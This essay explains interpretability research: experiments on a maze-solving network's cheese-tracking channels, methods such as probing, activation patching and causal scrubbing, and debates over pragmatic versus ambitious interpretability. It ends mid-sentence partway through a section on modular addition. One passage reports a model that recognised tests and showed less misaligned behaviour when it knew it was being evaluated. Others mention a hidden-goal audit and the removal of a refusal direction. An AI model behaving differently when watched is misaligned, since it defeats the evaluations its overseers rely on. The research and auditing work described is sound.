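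Behaviour provides something to explain. Nobody would have known from the maze network's parameters that the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. Behaviour also narrows down the candidate mechanisms. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases, patterns of breakdown and other "signatures" of particular algorithms, much as the input 100 distinguishes adding from looking up. Benchmark scores are less useful here because they record how often a model succeeds but not how it fails.

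Even experiments on a network's internals depend on measuring its behaviour. After overwriting a component's activation, researchers usually look at how the output changes. If they measure that change badly, they may draw the wrong conclusion about the component.

None of this conflicts with Kaplan and Craver, who were asking what an explanation must contain, while Williams and colleagues are asking how to find one. Both groups want explanations that show how a regularity arises from causal structure, so they disagree with anyone who thinks the regularity alone is enough.

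### Four uses of a model

How much the disagreement matters depends on what someone wants to do with a model. A summary measure is often the best tool for forecasting familiar cases. Running the maze network gives its exact action probabilities, but the formula needs only three measurements and lets a person quickly see which mazes favour the cheese. A description of the network's circuits would add little if the mazes stayed the same.

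Forecasts for unfamiliar cases are harder. Friedman thought that people learn the range of a formula from experience, so nobody can know in advance whether it will hold in a new setting. A physicist who understands air resistance can predict that a feather will fall slowly without first dropping one. Mechanistic knowledge of a network could help in the same way, but only if the network uses the same mechanism on the new inputs. In the bracket experiments, researchers derived a simplified attention head directly from the network's activations. It matched the network on familiar arrangements but failed on new ones.

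A formula fitted to outputs cannot do the third task, predicting the effect of an internal edit, because none of its variables refers to anything inside the network. An account that meets Kaplan and Craver's standard should predict such effects by design. But researchers can also learn the effects of an edit by trial and error. If adding a particular list of numbers to a layer reliably makes a model more polite, they can predict that it will do so again without knowing why. So a successful edit supports a detailed mechanistic claim only if the claim predicted something that trial and error would not have.

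Ruling out a hidden behaviour is the most demanding task. Suppose a program doubles each of a hundred numbers except 73, for which it prints zero. Trying every input would reveal the exception, but a language model has too many possible inputs to try. If 10,000 random tests reveal no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That still allows up to about 300 failures in a million uses, and it assumes that the tests resemble real use.

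A model that can recognise tests breaks this assumption. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this happening with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then compared its activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

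Here, combining behavioural tests with work on the model's internals revealed something that the original tests had missed. But the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. If so, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. Google DeepMind's team doubts this but considers it important to check. Even a rate of 0% after the subtraction would not have ruled out other hidden behaviours.

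A partial mechanistic account has the same limitation. Finding the instructions that turn 7 into 14 doesn't rule out another instruction that prints zero for 73. To rule that out by inspecting the program, someone would have to account for everything that can affect the output.

### A goal or several drives

There was a sharper disagreement about which description would best predict the maze network's behaviour. Grietzer and Turner suspected that the network has several context-dependent drives, which they call *shards*. One favours the cheese and another the top right, and each has more influence in situations like those in which training rewarded it. The alternative is that the mouse tries to maximise a single utility function, a fixed scale of value.

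In its simplest form, the alternative is easy to write down. Suppose the cheese is worth $V_c$ and the corner $V_k$, and each step of delay multiplies these values by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. At a decision square that is $n_c$ steps from the cheese and $n_k$ steps from the corner, the mouse should choose the cheese if

$$V_c\gamma^{n_c} > V_k\gamma^{n_k}$$

If the cheese and the corner are each worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, cheese 5 steps away has a discounted value of 0.59 and a corner 10 steps away has a discounted value of 0.35, so the mouse goes for the cheese. The rule correctly predicts that more steps to the cheese make the mouse less likely to get it. It also predicts that the mouse will get the cheese more often when the corner is farther away along the corridors, which fits the positive coefficient that had puzzled the researchers.

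However, the rule contains no straight-line distances. It implies that two mazes with the same step counts should produce the same choice, even if the cheese is much closer to the corner in a straight line in one of them. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner clearly influences the choice, which counts against the rule. An influence of the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese would also count against it, but the evidence for that influence is weak.

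Grietzer and Turner saw that a more sophisticated utility function might still work. They suggested one in which the mouse gains value on every turn for being near the top right, and a constant extra amount for sharing a square with the cheese. The mouse also discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Suppose, for example, that the mouse gets 10 points per turn minus its distance from the corner, and 6 more on the cheese. Cheese 4 squares from the corner gives 12 points per turn, which is more than the 10 available in the corner. Cheese 8 squares away gives only 8. Such a mouse would ignore cheese far from the corner, as the real one often does. Grietzer and Turner doubted that such a model would survive detailed testing but thought it deserved fair consideration.

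In a separate discussion, Turner objected partly that such functions are easy to invent. For any agent, we can define a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the agent then maximises reward perfectly. This reward function fails Dennett's criterion because it is as long as a list of the agent's actions and so compresses nothing. A short utility function that predicted the agent's behaviour in new mazes would not have this problem.

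Another participant replied that an agent can act consistently with a utility function without containing one, just as objects conserve momentum even if someone labels them with the wrong value. Turner accepted that behaviour can be described this way afterwards, but he was asking which theory had made the observed behaviour likely beforehand. Countless goals fit the training mazes equally well, including absurd ones such as heading for the bottom left in any unfamiliar maze. The theory that the network learned *some* goal compatible with training therefore gave little probability to what happened. Before seeing the results, Turner had predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right area and search for cheese more strongly once there.

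This is decent evidence for Turner's approach, although the comparison with a randomly picked goal favours it. Someone who gives more weight to simple goals would instead expect "reach the cheese" or "reach the corner". Either goal alone would still be wrong about many mazes, but it would do better than a random goal. A critic complained that Turner used words such as "motivations" without defining them, and that shards might turn out to be small agents with utility functions of their own. A mixture of drives with adjustable strengths can also fit a lot of behaviour after the fact.

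In the comments on Grietzer and Turner's post, a reader argued that the maze network was too weak to show how capable agents make decisions. The reader predicted that as agents improve, describing them as seeking the cheese would become both simpler and more accurate than describing them in terms of shards. The reader expected this to happen at or below human-level ability, and not only in mazes.

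Turner disagreed and offered to bet. He argued that even GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was better described as having shards, and so were people. He also denied that the maze network was weak, since even a version with a quarter as many channels per layer had mastered the training mazes. He doubted that layers of this type could represent an explicit search for the shortest path, however long the training. But he thought an agent with shards could still consider the consequences of its actions without running one search procedure for one fixed objective.

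The two then made more specific forecasts about DreamerV3, a learning method that also trains a model of the environment. The reader gave a 50% chance that an agent trained this way in the same mazes would get the cheese more than 90% of the time in the test mazes, and a 20% chance that it would get it more than 99% of the time. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. No one had run the experiment by the end of the discussion.

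On a related question, the reader predicted that a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares would find it more than 95% of the time. Turner pointed to existing results from Langosco and colleagues and complimented the reader on the prediction, but he had also found a few videos in which that network's mouse went elsewhere.

A high success rate would be weaker support for the reader's theory than it looks, because a mouse with a strong drive towards cheese would also always get the cheese. When both descriptions predict the same outcome, the simpler one is just more convenient. Their predictions differ more on whether the mouse turns back after heading towards the corner. For the simple discounting mouse, every step brings the corner closer and takes the cheese farther away, so it should turn back only by chance. A mouse with drives that depend on its surroundings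 might turn back when the corridor passes close to the cheese on the other side of a wall. The regressions can't detect this because they record one outcome per maze, but Grietzer and Turner suggest looking at the action probabilities on every square.

Editing the network could also help distinguish the two descriptions. If a single search procedure finds routes to whatever goal the mouse has, damaging it should disrupt trips to both the cheese and the corner. If the mouse has separate drives, damage might disrupt one kind of trip and not the other. Neither description specifies where in the network to look, so someone would have to add a mechanistic claim before testing this.

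### Practical results or understanding

Interpretability researchers have also argued among themselves about whether useful results are enough. In a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now judges most of its work by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on current models that should indicate progress towards making future AI systems safe. The team starts with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to complicated ones only if those fail.

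The main reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activations and how few features were active at once. These scores improved, but nobody knew what scores would be good enough for any purpose. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders did prove good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

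That failed prediction is directly relevant to the hope that understanding a network helps with distribution shift, but it is evidence against only one popular tool. A list of features does not describe how a network computes with them, so the failure does not count against mechanistic knowledge in general.

The team's proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. A proxy task can also test a prediction that follows from a mechanistic claim. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Using behaviour to test a claim about a model's internals in this way is close to what Williams and colleagues recommend.

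One critic objected in the comments that people can rarely foresee the use of an important discovery. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work by asking how it would be useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, practical steps. Google DeepMind's team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue it, but believes too many already prefer it.

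Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published four days after the announcement, defended the attempt to understand networks fully. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compared behavioural tests to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows the whole state of a program, often reveals several of the programmer's wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

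Gao denied that this research lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace activations with the values an explanation implies, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and check how much performance falls. All current methods score zero on the strictest such measures, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As an example of progress, Gao cited the GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, which includes more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team did this by training new networks that are easier to interpret, so the comparison does not show that anyone could simplify the GPT-2 circuit as much.

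A sceptical commenter asked what full understanding would enable anyone to do. Answering any question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer, and a large model contains too much detail for that. If good but fallible arguments are acceptable, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one. The commenter still liked most of the research Gao described and thought much of it more likely to apply to future systems.

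The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), criticizes the compromise from the other side. yogesh argues that researchers who study a model's internals both to understand the model and to improve a measured result usually end up doing only the second. Studying internals takes more effort than changing a prompt, but both are judged on the same task, so research that teaches people something loses support if it doesn't outperform prompting.

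Yogesh's example is a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that uses a language model to translate another model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic warned that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text might describe structure the activations do not contain. The method might therefore fail both as an explanation and as a safety monitor. This shows that a readable description can be unfaithful, but one method is little evidence that practical goals generally displace understanding. Google DeepMind's hidden-goal and refusal examples suggest that they need not.

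Others look for a middle position or ask a different question. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) agrees with the pragmatic side that research must be grounded in actual behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks how the pragmatic approach would ever change the overall prospects for safe AI. Ambitious work might one day guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly, whereas pragmatic work may only strengthen existing methods.

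A guarantee of that kind would require ruling out hidden behaviour, and neither fitted formulas nor partial mechanisms are enough to do that. Ruling it out is therefore the strongest reason to pursue ambitious research, though it is also where that research is least certain to succeed. Gao admits that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible, but argues that the attempt is worthwhile because the benefits of success would be very large.

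## Testing whether a measure corresponds to something inside

The number of steps to the cheese helps predict where the mouse goes, and the straight-line distance may too. To find out whether the maze network computes either quantity, researchers have to connect that quantity to particular activations. Four common tests for this are probing, activation patching, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing. They are described below roughly in order of how much each can establish.

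Hu and colleagues distinguish four things a researcher might want to establish about a network: that it *represents* some information, that it *uses* that information, what *role* each component plays, and how those roles depend on one another (their *organisation*). One test is rarely enough to establish all four. Every result also depends partly on how the researcher measured it. For example, some visualisations of what a network responds to look convincing but have little to do with the network's computation.

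### Probing

A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe for the straight-line distance $d$ has the form

$$\hat d = b + w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n$$

where each $a$ is an activation. The researcher records the activations in many mazes, chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that give the smallest squared errors, and then tests the probe on other mazes. The usual score is

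$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum(d-\hat d)^2}{\sum(d-\bar d)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average.

A probe has to be tested on mazes that weren't used to fit it. One layer about halfway through the maze network has 32,768 activations, so a probe of that layer could fit the distances in all 5,239 mazes exactly even if the activations were random numbers.

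The typical mistake is to conclude from a successful probe that the network uses the quantity. The quantity may be present but unused, like the look-up program's unread log. Hu and colleagues cite research on language models in which a probe's accuracy did not necessarily reflect how much the information affected the output.

When two measures are correlated, a probe for one may succeed even if the network represents only the other. If a layer encoded only the number of steps to the cheese, a linear probe for the straight-line distance could still reach an $R^2$ of about 0.785, because the two distances are closely correlated. A better probe would predict only the part of the straight-line distance that the number of steps does not explain.

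The maze researchers inspected the network's activations by eye and found some that tracked the cheese's location, but they did not publish a probe for distance. They used a maze editor built by Ulisse Mini and a tool built by Alex Turner that showed the activations changing as someone edited the maze. The layer halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly covers the picture. In channel 55, the activations were positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved when the cheese moved. The researchers counted eleven channels that tracked the cheese in this way.

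Moving only the cheese gives better evidence than a correlation across different mazes, because nothing else in the picture changes. But it shows only that the channels respond to the cheese, and later layers might not use those channels' output.

The other 117 channels might also jointly encode the cheese's location in a way that nobody would notice by looking at one channel at a time. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron that responded selectively to a feature of the task, but could still decode the feature from the remaining neurons together. A probe that uses only the 117 channels could check whether they encode the cheese's location.

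### Activation patching

To learn whether the output depends on some activations, a researcher can replace them while the network runs, let the remaining layers continue as normal, and see what changes. This is *activation patching*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, define the effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ as

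$$s_S(x) = M\bigl(f(x)\bigr)-M\bigl(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h]})\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\tilde h$ is the list of replacement activations, and $M$ is a number computed from the output, such as the probability of stepping towards the cheese. If that probability is 0.9 normally and 0.5 after the replacement, the effect is 0.4. The replacements usually come from a run on a different input, but some researchers use zeros or averages.

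When the replacements come from another input, a recovery score shows how far the patch moves the output towards the result for that input:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M(\text{patched})-M(\text{original})}{M(\text{other input})-M(\text{original})}$$

Suppose the mouse steps towards the cheese with probability 0.3 in one maze and 0.9 in another. If a patch from the second maze raises the probability in the first to 0.6, recovery is 50%. Barez and colleagues warn that this score becomes hard to interpret when its denominator, the difference between the two starting probabilities, is small. With starting probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52, a patch that raises the first to 0.53 has a recovery of 150%, although the probability rose by only 0.03.

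Patching can test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The circuit is necessary if replacing its activations impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers replace all activations outside the circuit. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

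Overwriting the output cell had the same effect in both doubling programs, so a patching result like this is not evidence of a component's role, though people often misread it that way. The size of an effect is also hard to interpret. If an activation normally lies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero disturbs the network much more than replacing 5.2 with 5.8, and later layers may never have received a zero there in training. Hu and colleagues add that later components compensate by different amounts on different inputs.

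The maze researchers made several changes of this kind. When Peli Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became slightly but reliably less inclined to seek the cheese, and he noticed no other effect on its behaviour.

A larger change to the activations had a larger effect. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and called the difference in activations the *cheese vector*. They then subtracted this vector from the activations wherever the mouse went in that maze. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so disruption alone does not explain the result.

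Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector removes the network's information about the cheese, whereas adding it only supplies information the network already has. If so, a vector from one maze should also work in another maze with cheese in the same place, and it did, as long as the two locations were within about two squares of each other. In some mazes, however, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese from the picture had different effects, so this explanation is incomplete.

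A reader of the March post by Mini and colleagues proposed trying the subtraction at other layers. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels would trivially remove it, and the reader expected the same at any layer still decoding the picture. The network would then start to plan at the layer where the method stopped working.

### Steering with one activation

The researchers also set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, even though there was no cheese there. This worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed that changing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time, but he had not measured this.

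To measure steering more systematically, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. Their score for a target $t$ steps away is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \bigl(p_1p_2\cdots p_t\bigr)^{1/t}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of taking the correct action at step $i$ of the shortest route. The score is therefore a kind of average probability of a correct step, and not the share of attempts that succeed.

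On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The difference is bigger than it looks. If every step had these probabilities, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without any mistake 1.3% of the time with the first edit and 2.6% with the second. (It could still make a mistake and reach the target later.)

The score was higher still when the researchers left the network alone and put real cheese on the target square. They concluded that the network has ways of tracking cheese besides these eleven channels. This is plausible, but their crude edits could also explain part of the gap. Real cheese produces a whole pattern in each channel, whereas the researchers changed one activation per channel, on a 16-by-16 grid that does not line up with the 25-by-25 maze. They also chose the size of the edit to channel 55 by hand,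 using a single maze. Copying all eleven channels from a run with cheese on the target square would show how much of the gap comes from the crude edits.

### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* is a patch whose result a proposed algorithm predicts in advance. The researcher writes down the algorithm, pairs one of its variables, $V$, with some part of the network, $S$, and picks two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher then runs the algorithm on the base but gives $V$ the value it has for the source, and runs the network on the base but gives $S$ the value it has for the source. If the pairing is right, the two outputs should match.

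*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of $n$ such pairs for which they do:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[f\bigl(b_j\bigr)_{S\leftarrow S(s_j)} = A\bigl(b_j\bigr)_{V\leftarrow V(s_j)}\Bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, and the bracketed term counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Replacing a 7 with a 10 partway through the doubling programs was an interchange intervention, with 7 as the base and 10 as the source. If a program adds two copies of its input, this replacement should make it output 17. The adding program does output 17, but the look-up program outputs 20. Over many pairs of different numbers, the claim that a program adds two copies of its input scores 100% for the adding program and 0% for the look-up program, even though both programs give the same outputs without the intervention.

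The score can be misleadingly high if many swaps should have no effect. Suppose an algorithm chooses between the cheese and the corner, and swapping its variable changes the choice in only 20% of pairs. If the unpatched network always makes the same choice as the algorithm, patching a component that the network never uses will still produce the algorithm's choice in the other 80%. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs in which the output should change.

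Mini and colleagues came close to this test. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations of the eleven cheese channels with those from another maze and checked the most likely action at a decision square. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. In the published examples, the mouse also heads for the other maze's cheese location when that location is near the top right and ignores it when it is far away, much as it does with real cheese.

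But the 40% counts any change of action, right or wrong. To measure interchange accuracy, the researchers could move the real cheese in the first maze to its location in the second, if that square is open. They could then check whether the unpatched network chooses the same action with the moved cheese as the patched network chose with the cheese in its original place. This would also help to interpret the 40%. If moving the real cheese changes the action 45% of the time, the eleven channels may transmit nearly all the information that matters, but if it changes the action 80% of the time, they probably transmit much less.

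### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also checks what a component does not do, which the previous tests mostly leave out. A researcher specifies what information each part of the network passes on, then replaces its activations with those from randomly chosen inputs that agree on that information. If a part passes on only the location of the cheese, for example, its activations can come from any maze with cheese in the same place. If the specification is correct, the network should perform about as well as before, because the replacements scramble only information that doesn't matter.

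The usual score is the share of *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. If these losses are 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, the explanation recovers 80%.

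The percentage depends on the baseline. With a baseline loss of 1.2 instead of 2.2, the same explanation recovers only 60%. Barez and colleagues describe a similar score for methods that reconstruct activations. Its baseline can come from zeros, averages or noise, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

A high score is also not evidence that an explanation is detailed. The claim that the output depends on the whole input in some unspecified way always scores 100%, because under that claim the researcher can't replace anything. The score is an average, so the scrubbed network could do better on some inputs and worse on others and still have the same average loss.

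Mini and colleagues used the method to test the claim that the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's location in the picture. They measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes, rather than the loss recovered, and compared the cheese channels with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
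|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven control channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the claim were exactly true, replacing the cheese channels with those from another maze with cheese in the same place would change nothing. The change was 0.88%, which is larger than for the control channels. These results were somewhat weaker than Turner would have expected if the claim were true. But the cheese's location made a difference of 0.38 percentage points for the cheese channels and hardly any for the control channels.

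The researchers gave two reasons why the table might understate the case. First, they had probably picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour, so any replacement would cause more disturbance. The changes for channel 55 were 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, compared with 0.06% in both cases for channel 52, which was chosen at random. Second, an average over the whole maze can hide a big change on the few squares that decide where the mouse ends up.

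A calculation supports the second reason. We can adapt the formula for loss recovered by treating unchanged behaviour as a perfect score and the result for cheese in a different place as the baseline. The average change over all squares then gives

$$\frac{0.88-1.26}{0-1.26} \approx 30\%$$

whereas the changes in the most likely action at decision squares, 11% and 40%, give about 73%. The experiments used different numbers of mazes, but most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. The decision squares seem more relevant to whether the mouse chooses the cheese. For the mouse's behaviour as a whole, a reader suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it.

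Together, the steering and replacement experiments give good evidence that the eleven channels carry the cheese's location and that the network uses it. They also suggest that the channels carry other information that affects the mouse's behaviour less.

### A motivation or a belief

The researchers described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader of the March post asked why they did not regard it as the network's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the network's belief rather than its motivation.

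Grietzer replied that the various cheese channels seem to start separate computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. Turner added that by "motivation" he meant whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese. On this definition, changing the network's representation of the cheese's location is one way to change its motivation.

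The reader agreed that motivations must consist of simpler operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. Such an agent might make complicated plans, and it would be hard to predict how a changed belief would affect them. Turner agreed that this was impractical for controlling very capable AI, and was more interested in how training produces motivations.

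The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides accept that channel 55 carries a location and that later layers use it to steer the mouse there. In Hu and colleagues' terms, they agree that the network uses the channel but disagree about its role. The existing experiments can't easily settle this, because the network's only use for the cheese's location during training was to go there.

Further training could show which of the two descriptions is better. Suppose researchers trained the network to avoid cheese, and channel 55 still marked the cheese afterwards. If the mouse then moved away from wherever they placed a large activation, the channel would be better described as carrying a location, with the attraction or avoidance arising in later layers. Adding the cheese vector did not strengthen cheese-seeking, which also fits this description slightly better, although a motivation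 might have a maximum strength.

### From location to distance

None of these experiments shows that the network computes the straight-line distance to the cheese. It would need the cheese's location to compute that distance, but also to compute the number of steps to the cheese or the cheese's distance from the corner, so evidence that it uses the location is equally compatible with it computing any of the three variables in the regression.

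Closeness could also influence the mouse without any activation representing a distance. In a convolutional layer, each activation depends only on a small neighbourhood in the layer before, so information about the cheese spreads outwards from layer to layer. If the signal weakens as it spreads, the cheese will influence a nearby mouse more strongly than one farther away. Straight-line distance would then help predict the mouse's choices even though the network never calculates it.

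To decide between such possibilities, researchers need to know what happens after the cheese channels. A later project on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer. Many of its channels can be clearly interpreted as instructions to go up, down, left or right. Following these instructions leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right 5×5 squares, but often leads to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. The choice between the cheese and the corner therefore seems to be visible by that layer, but this does not show how the network makes it.

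Path patching could help to fill the gap. It works like activation patching, but replaces only what one component sends to another and leaves the first component's other connections alone. Researchers could use it to find out which of the direction channels depend on channel 55, and through which layers. Testing every connection separately takes a great many runs, so Barez and colleagues also describe a faster approximation called edge attribution patching:

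$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}}\bigl(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}}-h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\bigr)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is what component $i$ sends to component $j$. The formula takes the difference between its values in a normal run and in a run on an altered input, and multiplies it by how steeply the output responds to a small change in $h_{ij}$. This gives estimates for all connections after two ordinary runs and one backward calculation, but they can be badly wrong if the output does not change in proportion to the change in $h_{ij}$.

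*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) groups the maze study with work that identifies what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it learned. Its own subject is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Some of this network's channels hold plans for moving boxes. When the researchers adjusted the network's weights, the plans spread farther across a 40-by-40 puzzle without fading, and the network solved it. This is closer to evidence about a procedure, because the edit targeted how plans spread and not just the information in them.

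### A test with matched mazes

Researchers could test whether straight-line distance matters by comparing mazes that differ in that distance and in as little else as possible. Apart from Grietzer and Turner's few informal edits, there seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

Suppose the corner is at (24, 24) and the decision square is at (8, 14). In the *near* maze, the cheese is at (10, 16), which is 2.8 squares from the decision square in a straight line. In the *far* maze, it is at (16, 10), which is 8.9 squares away. Both locations are 16.1 squares from the corner. The researchers arrange the walls so that the route from the decision square to the cheese takes 16 steps in both mazes, and the route to the corner is the same length in both. They should also match the number of turns, because a 16-step route to the nearer cheese would otherwise tend to wind more.

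The network might simply prefer cheese at (10, 16) to cheese at (16, 10). To cancel this out, half the pairs should be mirror images, with the decision square at (14, 8), so that the cheese at (16, 10) is the nearer one.

With the mouse on the decision square, the researchers record

$$q = \ln\frac{P(\text{step towards the cheese})}{P(\text{step towards the corner})}$$

Researchers can read both probabilities directly from the network, so random sampling of actions does not affect the result. If only the number of steps matters, $q$ should be the same on average in near and far mazes. If straight-line closeness also attracts the mouse, $q$ should be higher in the near mazes. If $q$ does not differ, there is little reason to look for straight-line distance inside the network.

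If there is a difference, the researchers can use some of the pairs to fit a probe for straight-line distance. Because the other distances are the same within each pair, the probe can't succeed by reading the number of steps. It might still read the cheese's location, so the next stage is an interchange intervention on new pairs. The researchers run the network on a far maze and replace the activations that the probe picked out with those from the matching near maze. They also design the far maze so that the near maze's cheese location lies beside the route to the corner, which makes the possible explanations predict different results:

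| What the replaced activations carry | Predicted result in the far maze |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the cheese | $q$ rises towards its value in the near maze |
| Location of the cheese | $q$ falls, because the mouse heads for the near maze's cheese location |
| Nothing that the network uses | $q$ stays the same |

For example, suppose $q$ is 0.5 in the near maze and −0.5 in the far one. Counting only the two relevant actions, the mouse steps towards the cheese 62% of the time in the near maze and 38% in the far one. If the activations carry the distance and are the network's only source of it, replacing the far maze's activations with the near maze's should raise 38% to about 62%, and the opposite replacement should lower 62% to about 38%. Swapping activations between two near mazes with different walls should have little effect. Replacing the eleven cheese channels should lower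 $q$, because there is already good evidence that they carry the cheese's location.

The mouse might also behave differently in the matched mazes even though replacing activations never transfers the difference. This could happen if the cheese's influence fades as it spreads through the layers, or if the probe picked out the wrong activations. The regression would then have identified a real influence on the mouse, but researchers would have no evidence that the network computes a distance.

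Researchers could repeat the experiment on the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with other cheese areas. They should not expect to find the same information in channel 55. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. The repetition would succeed if researchers found activations with the same effect on $q$ anywhere in the network.

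## Different mechanisms behind the same outputs

Nobody has proposed a complete algorithm for the maze network, so it is hard to say how many would fit the evidence. Researchers have proposed several complete algorithms for much smaller networks trained on arithmetic. They found that networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, and two research teams have drawn different conclusions from the same kind of network.

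The best-studied task is *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. Numbers modulo 12 run from 0 to 11 and then start again, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and found that the networks place the numbers on circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that networks can use such circles in at least two ways, which the paper calls Clock and Pizza.

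Both methods start by placing each number $t$ at the angle $w_kt$, where $w_k = 360^\circ k/p$. Here $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. The number 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1), and the number 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5).

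The Clock method adds the two angles. Since the network has coordinates and not angles, it has to multiply:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 3 + 5, the new cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the new sine is 1 × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = −0.87. The point (−0.5, −0.87) is at 240°, which is the position of 8.

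The Pizza method averages the two points instead. The average of (0, 1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, 0.75), which lies inside the circle at 120°. Doubling this angle gives 240°, so the answer is again 8. The method also works for sums above 12. The average of 9 and 11 is at 300°, and doubling that gives 600°, which is the same direction as 240°. All the averages that lead to 8 therefore lie on one line through the centre. The points closest to each line form a pair of opposite slices, which gives the method its name.

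Both methods give every possible answer $c$ a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score:

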